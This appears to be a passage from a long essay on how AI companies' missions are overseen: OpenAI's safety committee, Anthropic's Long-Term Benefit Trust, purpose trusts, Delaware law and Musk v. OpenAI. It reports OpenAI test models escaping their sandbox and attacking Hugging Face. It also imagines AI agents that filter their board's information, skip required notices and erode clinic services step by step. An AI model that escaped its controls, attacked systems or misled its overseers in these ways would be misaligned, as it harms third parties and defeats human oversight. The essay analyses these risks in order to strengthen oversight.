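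OpenAI's later delays are harder to interpret. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development of a new model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, a step OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Management can order such delays under its own rules, so they are not evidence that the committee forced anything. Outside pressure may also have contributed. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the September decision within a wider industry push to slow development.

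A more troubling test came that summer, and it did not involve a release. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the sequence, largely from OpenAI's own reports:

- On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
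- On July 4, the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- The agents then attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions.
- OpenAI did not realize for a week that its own models were responsible.

The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could presumably have ordered the tests to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt a release would not have helped, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them. Staff made the important decisions within days, and a committee briefed only on finished models would have missed them all.

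Not For Private Gain also points out that the committee's members are all part-time, and it found no public evidence that anyone works full-time on oversight for them. The paper comes from critics of OpenAI, and the company may have arrangements it has not announced. The foundation could ask for more help, because the agreement with the California Attorney General obliges the company to provide the staff, research and AI models that the foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

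It may not have pressed the point. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", even though the nonprofit can stop the company's products.

### A board above AI agents

All of this evidence comes from a company run by people. If AI agents ran it instead, the board would gain one large advantage, because nobody could organize a staff revolt and the board could replace the agents with a different model over a weekend.

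The board could come to depend on the agents in other ways, which makes the advantage smaller than it looks. If only the agents know the suppliers, the passwords and the reasons for last month's decisions, dismissing them might close the clinics faster than the chat plan would. To prevent that, the board would need a replacement system that already had the records and had practised running the business. Investors could still threaten to withdraw their money, as they could in 2023.

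If a company had no human staff, its board would also lose the people who might warn it, unless the founders arranged for others to do so. Employees can refuse an order, speak to a director privately, or testify years later, as a former OpenAI safety employee did.

The worst problem would probably be that the board depends on the agents for information. The agents would write the board papers, choose which risks to mention, and draft the minutes of the meeting that reviewed their conduct. Human managers already do much of this. When OpenAI strengthened its safety committee in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The memorandum entitles Kolter only to what the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else it is given about safety, so a fact that management leaves out of the board's papers may never reach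 him.

Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. AI agents do not clearly belong to any of those groups, so a court might be less willing to treat directors as informed if they approved a plan after reading only the agents' summary. That would be useful because it would give directors a personal reason to look at the original records.

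A human board could not review much of what the agents do. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent one minute on each would need nearly 1,200 hours, or about 29 working weeks, but the attack took a weekend. Adding directors or monthly meetings would not close that gap.

Outside inspectors can help with both problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site to evaluate the company's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Inspectors like these would be most useful to a board if they reported to it directly, without management editing their findings first.

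The board can also list a few decisions that the agents may not carry out until the directors have voted, rather than try to keep up with the agents. A power to halt is only useful if the directors notice a danger in time, whereas a reserved decision has to wait for them, so a slow board costs the company money instead of allowing a breach. The bank or the landlord should also know about the list, so that an agent that ignores it cannot complete the transaction.

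The list for the clinics would begin with any closure. A board of five could demand the appointment records, send someone to talk to the nurses, and take a month to decide whether chat counts as primary care. The board would be good at this because the question is important, comes up rarely, and requires judgment more than speed.

A human board would be bad at noticing a closure that nobody proposed. The agents might stop replacing nurses who leave, cut the opening hours, and steer new patients to chat because each step lowers the cost per consultation. By the time the agents asked for a vote, the building could be empty. To catch this, the directors would need a few figures that the agents do not compile, such as the number of patients a nurse saw in person each month, and something or someone to watch the smaller decisions between meetings.

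Even a diligent board might approve the closure, and a court would probably let the decision stand. The patients' protection would then depend on who had chosen the directors. If the investors who gain from cheaper consultations had chosen them, taking the decision away from the agents would have done little to help the patients.

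## What does a purpose trust such as Anthropic's add?

The clinics' founders could transfer the power to choose directors from investors to a *purpose trust*. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property, such as a house or shares, and must use it to benefit particular people. In a purpose trust, they must use it to pursue a stated purpose, which for the clinics would be affordable primary care. If the trust holds a share that elects most of the board, the investors who gain from cheaper consultations no longer choose who rules on the closure plan.

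### Enforcing a trust that has no beneficiaries

If the trustees of an ordinary trust misuse its property, the beneficiaries can sue them. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to sue. For charitable trusts, that person is usually the attorney general. English courts long refused to uphold most non-charitable purpose trusts, largely because nobody could enforce them.

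The leading case, *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), involved a purpose even vaguer than the clinics'. A woman had left money in her will for whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" the bishop might approve. Those words covered more than charity, so the attorney general could not enforce the trust, and the judge, Sir William Grant, held that it failed. He explained that there must be somebody "in whose favour the court can decree performance". Without such a person, the bishop could have decided both what counted as benevolence and whether he had used the money for it.

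Delaware and many other American states now allow purpose trusts for noncharitable purposes. Under Delaware's statute, the trust agreement can name who may enforce the trust, so the clinics' founders could name a patients' association. Patients cannot sue over the mission of a public benefit corporation, because only stockholders have standing, so a well-chosen enforcer might be the most useful thing a trust could add.

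The outdoor clothing company Patagonia is the best-known business with an owner of this kind. In 2022 the family of its founder, Yvon Chouinard, gave all the voting stock, which was 2% of the shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on environmental causes. The trust can therefore choose the whole board and decide whether the charter changes, but its trustees gain nothing if the company makes more money by polluting. The family still chooses and oversees the trust's leaders, so nobody yet knows how the arrangement will work without them.

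### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust controls much less than Patagonia's. It has the same purpose as the company, and its main asset is the only Class T share, which has no economic rights. The trustees can use the share to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, but not to vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

The trust can have up to five trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors and colleagues after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman compare this to how the directors of a nonprofit hospital fill seats on their own board. The three lawyers advised Anthropic on the design, so they know it well but have reason to favor it.

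The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or because the expense would be clearly unreasonable. The right to ask could matter a great deal, because trustees who know what to ask for don't have to rely on board papers written by management.

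Anthropic must also notify the trustees before it takes certain actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous commentator's reading of the charter in force shortly before the company listed its shares. Notice is weaker than a veto, because trustees who disliked a deal would have to persuade the directors they had elected to stop it, or replace those directors in time.

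*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees have influence mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. Press accounts sometimes make the trust sound stronger. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions.

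### Choosing the interpreters

The trust therefore chooses most of the people who interpret the mission, and leaves the interpreting to them. Suppose again that Anthropic has finished a model that is very useful and somewhat dangerous. The trustees can tell the directors what they think about releasing it, and can elect different directors, but they cannot forbid the release or declare that it would breach the charter.

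Even the directors might not make that decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board decide on such releases. If the executives decide, the trustees are two steps away from the decision they care about most.

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted them to deal with extreme events, and expected them to influence the company through incentives. Its theory was that directors who answer to the trustees as well as to stockholders would make sure that the company's leaders test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor reaches the market first.

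A director whom trustees can remove for ignoring a risk will probably read "responsible" more strictly than one whom only investors can remove. But the trustees can't object to a decision they haven't heard about, and dismissing a director is a drastic response to one bad reading of the charter, so they might reasonably let several pass before acting.

Most of the public interpretation of Anthropic's mission comes from the company itself. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) explains how it defines success under its charter and assesses its own progress. It divides the mission into five "pillars", one of which is that AI strengthens democracy and global stability, although the purpose clause mentions neither. The trustees contribute a closing commentary of about two pages. Anthropic's interpretation is at least specific enough for outsiders to dispute, but the operating agents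 still wrote the standard and assessed their own work against it.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a trust for its Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts should stay up. Under a trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. The promise is cautious, but a user who wins a case can point to both the decision and Meta's commitment. By contrast, nobody can take a dispute about Anthropic's mission to its trustees and get a ruling that binds the company.

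### Who can hold the trustees to their purpose

Anthropic's trust needs an enforcer too. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement authorizes Anthropic itself to enforce the trust, along with groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough.

Management and stockholders are strange people to rely on if the danger is that the trustees will be too lenient. Management would have the right to complain if the trustees became too friendly with it, but little reason to do so. Stockholders could also sue, but most would be asking a court to make the trustees care less about their profits. A few might sue anyway, since some of Anthropic's employees and early investors own stock and care about safety. Someone harmed by one of the company's models could not sue to enforce the trust unless they also belonged to a qualifying group of stockholders.

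The list makes more sense as protection against trustees who neglect the company's commercial interests. The trust's purpose includes a responsible balance between profit and public benefit, so stockholders could argue that trustees who tried to stop all sales had abandoned that purpose. The clinics' patients would instead need protection from trustees who give commercial interests too much weight.

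### From the 2023 design to the 2026 listing

In 2023 the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic thought that a young company usually works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. It also created a board seat for recent investors, to represent them directly.

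The rules for changing the trust reflected the same caution. The trustees could change it with the stockholders' agreement. Until the trustees had the power to elect a majority of the board, they could also change it with the directors' agreement instead. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe and made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power.

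By the time Anthropic went public, another group had gained power. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to give its founders collective control over most corporate matters. On November 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its public offering had closed, with investors buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. They bought one of five kinds of stock:

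| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, with a combined limit of 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
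| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders' share is unusual because it separates control almost completely from ownership. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the founders could give away 98% of their stock and keep their majority, and issuing new shares would not dilute it. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes split the same way as the public's Class A votes.

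The founders' control ends once fewer than three of the seven have been at the company for 90 days in a row. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, notes that this could happen in five years or in thirty. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees could outlast everyone who designed their role. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A new majority of stockholders would therefore take longer to replace the directors it can vote on. If the Class T share passed to an owner with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

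The new structure protects the mission well against investors, because the public cannot outvote the founders, and Amazon and Google normally cannot vote at all. It protects the mission much less against the founders. They include Anthropic's chief executive and president and are among the people it is most important to hold to the mission, yet they control every general stockholder vote on which they agree.

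The trust's power has weakened one ordinary check on management. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominations and governance committee. According to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The loss is small because the trustees still choose their four directors, but Amodei is one of the managers the directors will supervise.

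### Can anyone overrule the trustees?

Early critics worried that stockholders could remove the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor the size of the supermajority that could override the trustees. If a few investors such as Amazon and Google held enough stock, they might easily reach that supermajority. The essay argued, fairly at the time, that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, though it did not prove that the trust was powerless.

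Readers of the company's charter later found the missing voting thresholds, which made an investor revolt look difficult. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an online reference that uses an AI model to check its entries, gives the threshold as 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% after that. Non-voting preferred stock did not count toward the earlier threshold. The charter also offered an alternative route that depended on the founders' own stock.

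Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company. Together the founders therefore own roughly a tenth of all the stock, and a larger share of the voting stock. On figures like these, outside investors would have needed nearly every other vote to reach 85% and overrule the trustees without the founders' help.

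In October 2026, loops read the charter, which Anthropic had amended the month before, and found no provision that let other stockholders override the trust. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trustees' consent. Any override provision therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

The agreement is now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed it and the founders' agreement on October 26, among 33 exhibits to its application to sell shares. The company should have published the agreement three years earlier, when it first asked the public to be reassured by the trust, but anyone can now check what the trustees may do and who may stop them.

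Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus is consistent with this but does not establish it. The founders' 50.1% applies to general matters and excludes the election of the trust's directors, so the founders cannot vote those directors out and would instead have to change the trust or its share. Employees vote only on certain limited matters, so their votes would help only if those matters include such a change. Whether the two groups can make the change depends on the amendment clauses of the trust agreement and the charter. Until someone sets those out in detail, his conclusion is best treated as one careful reader's interpretation.

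If he is right, "powerless" would still be too strong. The founders could not act alone, and the trustees could dismiss a director at once, while a campaign to override the trustees would take time and attract attention. But the staff would then hold the deciding votes in a fight between management and the trustees, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's version would at least let employees vote instead of threatening to resign. Rijo notes that they lose their voting stock if they join a rival, so those who left for a competitor in protest would have no vote.

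The company has a good argument for some kind of override, because trustees can misread a mission like anyone else. They might decide, for example, that humanity's long-term benefit requires Anthropic to stop building advanced models immediately, and appoint directors who agree. If they were wrong and nobody could correct them, the purpose clause would mean whatever five people thought it meant, and those five would be the lawgivers Hoadly warned about. Anthropic also called the trust an experiment and said that people rarely get something like this right on the first try.

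This argument leaves open who should hold the override. By Hoadly's reasoning, the founders have some claim to correct a bad reading of the mission, because they wrote it. But they also run the company, so they could use the override to overturn a good reading that they found inconvenient. The 2023 failsafe had a similar weakness, since it relied on investors who wanted a return. Requiring approval from someone who neither runs the company nor wants a return from it would be safer but slower.

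### The people on the trust

The founders also helped choose the trustees. Anthropic's board selected the first five after a year-long search. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but could also raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Someone had to appoint the first trustees, and founders who care about a mission may choose better than strangers would. The founders' direct influence has also faded, since by October 2026 only one of the original five trustees, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving. The trustees choose new members themselves, but they consult Anthropic each time, and no outside group has the same right to be consulted. A group that selects its own members can keep its founders' outlook long after they have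 gone, which may be good or bad depending on the outlook.

The trustees' expertise has changed since 2023. The first group included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. In late October 2026 there were four trustees:

- Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
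- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

None of the trustees became known for work in AI safety, which the prospectus lists first among the fields trustees are meant to come from. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a serious criticism of a group whose main task is to prepare for extreme events. In the trust's defense, the trustees' job is to judge people more than models, and they have a right to use the company's resources to get technical advice. But they have to recognize when that advice is poor and choose directors who can do the same. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

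The trust has also lost a trustee whose skills bear directly on interpretation. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trustees, but his name was not among the four trustees in October. A former judge has spent years deciding what disputed words require, which few economists or physicists have done.

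Vacancies have done more immediate damage. Jay Kreps, a director the trust had elected, resigned in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October. The trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, but according to loops, his departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the charter then in force normally let the chief executive break a tie.

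The trust's appointees had only briefly been a majority of the board. Longterm Wiki's dates suggest that the trust's right to elect a majority took full effect in November 2024. Judging by the directors whom loops lists, its appointees first outnumbered the others when Narasimhan joined in April 2026, about a month before Kreps left. The trustees may have been searching carefully, and few people with the right experience have no business ties to a company as large as Anthropic. But electing directors is almost their only formal power, and they left a good part of it unused while the company was preparing to go public.

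None of this shows how the trustees would behave in a crisis, because there is no public record of them removing a director or forcing the company to change course. They may have influenced decisions in private, but the public can't tell whether they have, and their annual reappointment by fellow trustees does little to help.

### A trust above the clinics' agents

All this experience comes from a company run by people. If AI agents ran it instead, a trust like Anthropic's would have one fewer group to oppose it, because the agents would own no stock and could not vote to override the trustees. There would also be no staff to hold Class E shares. An override that needed employees' votes might then become unusable or pass entirely to the founders, depending on how it was drafted. A company that expects to replace its staff with agents should decide in advance what happens to the override.

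The trustees would also have even less direct knowledge of the facts. Under Anthropic's design, the company notifies the trustees before it takes certain actions. If the clinics copied this design, the agents would decide which actions required notice and would write the notices. An agent that regarded the move to chat as a change in how the clinics deliver care, and the closures as a detail of that change, might never notify the trustees.

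The clinics' founders could write a better agreement. It could give the trustees direct access to the appointment and staffing records, so that they would learn of a clinic with no nurse even if the agents didn't mention it. It could require notice of any closure or long reduction in opening hours, and delay the change until the trustees had replied. It could also set a deadline for the trustees to fill an empty board seat, and name someone else to fill it if they missed the deadline.

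The founders could also let the trustees rule on the purpose clause directly. Anthropic had sensible reasons to leave such decisions to directors, who know more about the business and owe legal duties to the company. But the clinics' trustees would have perhaps two or three disputes a year, about words such as "affordable" and "care", while Anthropic's would face a huge number of judgments about a technology that changes every month. The clinics' trustees could publish their rulings so that the agents, directors and patients knew what the charter required.

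Such trustees might still approve the closures, because they had come to trust the agents or believed that chat was better for most people. The patients' association could challenge them only if the founders had named it as an enforcer, and it would have to persuade a judge that five disinterested people had misunderstood the words "primary care".

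## Can courts and outside tribunals interpret the mission?

A judge has all four of the interpreter's powers. She can make the clinics hand over their records, rule on what "primary care" means, order the buildings to stay open, and fine the company if it closes them anyway. Neither the agents nor the investors choose or pay her. But she cannot start a case herself, and most disputes about a mission never reach a judge.

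A case about the clinics' charter would need a claimant with standing who sues before the legal deadline. The claimant would have to identify a legal duty that someone had broken, because American judges generally don't answer abstract questions about what a charter means. The judge would also have to be able to order a remedy for the breach. If any of these is missing, the case can end before the judge considers the purpose clause.

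### Stockholders with enough shares

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to meet a balancing duty. Under section 367, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over that duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

Stockholders of ordinary companies can bring a *derivative suit*, in which they sue on the company's behalf, and the law sets no minimum holding for doing so, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law course materials. The rules for public benefit corporations have become stricter. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) covered only derivative suits, while the current section covers every kind of action, so a stockholder cannot avoid the minimum by suing in their own name.

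The exception for listed companies makes a large difference for a company the size of Anthropic. Based on share counts that journalists reported before it listed in November 2026, 2% of the company is about 340 million shares, worth roughly $28 billion at the offering price of $83. None of the founders owned that much alone. Now about 24,000 shares would be enough at that price, and a few dozen worried employees or small investors could probably pool that many.

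If the clinic chain were listed, the patients' association could gain the right to bring a derivative suit by buying $2 million of its stock. Delaware generally requires a derivative claimant to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made, so the association would have to buy before then.

Winning would be much harder than getting into court, because the statute protects directors who are informed and disinterested. The judge might consider "affordable primary care" only to check that the closure plan was not absurd under that phrase.

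The remedy is limited too. Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones or those made in bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance properly has not, for this purpose, been disloyal or acted in bad faith, unless the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder might still get an order stopping the closures, which is what the patients need. But directors who know they won't have to pay damages have less reason to worry about the charter before they act.

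The clinics' founders could use that last exception to make directors personally liable for ignoring the mission, though they might then struggle to recruit directors. As a gentler option, the statute also lets a charter require regular certification by an outside body. A certifier could visit the clinics without waiting for a lawsuit, but it could not order anyone to keep them open.

### Charities, their donors and the attorney general

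A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries may be children, strangers or the whole public. The law therefore relies mainly on the state's attorney general to enforce its purpose. Until 1964, nobody else in California could sue to enforce a charitable trust.

That year, the state's Supreme Court decided *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. A minority of the college's trustees wanted to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school, and the court let them sue. It reasoned that the attorney general could not watch every charity without help, and that a few trustees with duties of their own were unlikely to bring many lawsuits. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public.

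Donors have been able to sue in narrower circumstances. In 2005, a California appeals court let a donor sue the foundation of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), over a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The gift was meant to support basic science research and was to go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA had allegedly failed to hire anyone qualified. These terms were far easier to apply than most missions, because a judge can determine whether a professor does research without deciding what benefits humanity.

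Even if the chain were a charity, the clinics' patients would have to show a special interest in its purpose, beyond what any member of the public has, or persuade the attorney general to act for them.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The most prominent attempt to have a court enforce an AI company's mission was Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI, donated about $38 million to it, and left its board in 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the next year and then moved nearly all its intellectual property and employees there. Musk sued in federal court in August 2024, when he was already running a competitor, xAI.

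His main claim was *breach of charitable trust*, meaning that he had given the money for a particular charitable purpose and OpenAI had used it for something else. He said the terms of his gifts required OpenAI to stay a nonprofit and to make its technology open source, or free for others to use and modify. OpenAI replied that he had made a general donation with no such terms. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had indicated that the whole case would depend on whether there was a binding agreement.

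The evidence for one was mostly email, and nobody had written a gift agreement. In 2015 Altman described a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Two years later, as the founders argued about raising money through a for-profit company, Musk threatened to stop his funding unless they committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

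In November 2024 Musk asked the judge to block OpenAI's conversion until the trial. She refused the following March in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She called his chance of proving the claim "a toss-up", which was not enough to justify such an unusual step. But she also quoted OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which promised technology that "will benefit the public" and would be open source "when applicable". She wrote that if a trust existed, the public would benefit from an order protecting those aims.

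OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue. He had given much of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at financial firms that own the money and let the donor recommend where it goes. OpenAI said he had therefore given up any legal interest in it. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument in January 2026. According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she held that a person who creates a charitable trust can enforce it, and that using an intermediary made no difference when the intermediary had passed the money on as he advised. She thought that ruling the other way would make a great many charitable gifts harder to enforce. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms for trial.

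The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors only advised the judge, who had to make the decision herself. The jurors heard from Musk, Altman, two of the directors who had removed Altman in 2023, and Microsoft's chief executive. They also heard that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written in his private journal in 2017 that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk.

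On May 18, 2026, the jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was already hearing evidence about remedies, and Musk's expert was explaining how he traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations, when a clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge adopted the verdict as her own decision and dismissed the claims.

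Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Eight days after the verdict, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case about competition law.

Musk will have difficulty on appeal. Appeals judges seldom overturn a finding of fact, and Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. The use of an advisory jury is unusual and may matter slightly. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that using a jury can support an outcome's legitimacy, but that an advisory verdict technically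 has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal would therefore have to address the judge's own decision.

### When a slow change becomes a breach

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was "a substantive one" because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical and pointed out that it included no finding on whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Both are partly right. The jury resolved a factual dispute about what Musk knew and when, but it did not decide what OpenAI had promised or whether the company had kept its promise.

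Deadlines for lawsuits are useful because memories fade, people lose documents, and investors need to know when their deals are safe from being undone. But deadlines work badly when an organization leaves its mission gradually. Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust, counted from when he discovered it or should have. OpenAI said any breach was plain by 2019, when it announced the for-profit subsidiary. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits.

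A donor in that position can easily sue too early or too late. In 2019 OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and investors' returns were capped. By 2024 it could answer that he should have complained in 2019. The clinics' patients would have the same problem if the agents ran a building down gradually. No single step would look worth a lawsuit, and by the time the building closed, a judge might find that the patients should have known a year or two earlier.

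The founders could reduce the problem by writing down an event that counts as a breach, such as any month in which a clinic has no nurse. They could also agree in the charter or a contract that each new month counts as a separate breach, although a court would ultimately decide whether that extends the deadline.

### What the case leaves untested

The clinics would have learned little about how judges read a broad mission even if Musk had won completely. His two terms concerned OpenAI's legal form and its source code. A judge could have decided whether OpenAI was still a nonprofit in the sense the founders meant without deciding whether any particular model "benefits all of humanity". When Molo asked what an AI researcher could discuss on the witness stand, Gonzalez Rogers replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

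Nobody yet knows whether an American court would rule that a release breaches an AI company's mission, or what remedy it would order. Musk wanted the money paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board. Those are drastic orders to base on some emails, and the judge might well have chosen something milder.

The case was more useful as a source of facts. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge a company's governance because companies are "not required to make very much public". At this trial, though, witnesses had to answer under oath. Kolter's account of the two requested delays came from his testimony, and Brockman had to hand over his journal. No board or trust described so far has obtained evidence like this from unwilling managers.

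The case was slow, though. The verdict came 21 months after Musk filed his federal suit, even with the early trial the judge had offered on the central claims. She expected that the whole case would not be ready until 2027 or 2028. OpenAI completed its reorganization in October 2025, while the suit was still pending.

The case also needed a very rich claimant with motives of his own. In February 2025 Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they must stay in a charity. A self-interested claimant can still be right about the law, and perhaps only someone with a grudge and a fortune would have paid for the case. But relying on such claimants is a poor way to choose which disputes about a mission get a hearing.

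### What attorneys general can do without a trial

An attorney general has no competing product and usually has more time to sue. California's has ten years to sue over charitable assets. Much of an attorney general's influence comes without a lawsuit, because the office can demand a charity's records, question its directors and threaten to sue. A California charity must also notify the attorney general before it disposes of substantially all its assets, so the office can object before the deal is done.

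California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did this with OpenAI. Musk asked him to join the lawsuit, and he declined. Musk and a former OpenAI director, Shivon Zilis, had also asked him for *relator status*, which would have let them pursue a claim that OpenAI's directors had profited from the charity's dealings. By law, only certain people could bring that claim, including current directors, current officers and anyone with the attorney general's permission. Bonta had not replied to the request by March 2025, and the judge dismissed the claim.

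Bonta and his Delaware counterpart instead negotiated the commitments that OpenAI made in October 2025, which gave the safety committee power to halt a release. Musk's lawsuit probably would not have secured that power, because a judge mostly decides whether someone has already broken a duty. An attorney general who can hold up a transaction can ask for new safeguards in return for letting it go ahead.

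The bargain also had drawbacks. The attorneys general did not publish a ruling on what OpenAI's mission requires, so the next company that considers leaving a nonprofit can copy the terms but will have no interpretation to guide it. An attorney general also has the most leverage before a deal closes. Afterwards, the office has to notice that a company is breaking its commitments and assign lawyers who are also needed for fraud, pollution and other cases. In most states the attorney general is also elected, and voters' interest in AI may change from year to year.

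These powers apply only where there is a charity to protect. OpenAI was one, and its foundation still is. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, so the attorney general has no charitable assets to protect there. The clinics' founders could put the chain under a nonprofit if they wanted this kind of enforcer, but the patients still could not make the attorney general act on their complaint.

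### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also set up its own tribunal and promise to obey it. The most developed example in technology is Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in October 2020 and published its first rulings three months later.

Meta committed $130 million to the board's trust in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the members and staff, so Meta cannot immediately stop their salaries after an unwelcome ruling. It can still apply slower pressure by not adding money when the fund runs low.

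A user who has lost an appeal within Meta can take the case to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board picks a few that raise wider issues. A panel of members studies the post, questions Meta, and compares the company's decision with its published rules, its stated values and international human rights standards. The panel then drafts a decision, which a majority of the whole board must approve. The board publishes its reasons, including any disagreement among the members.

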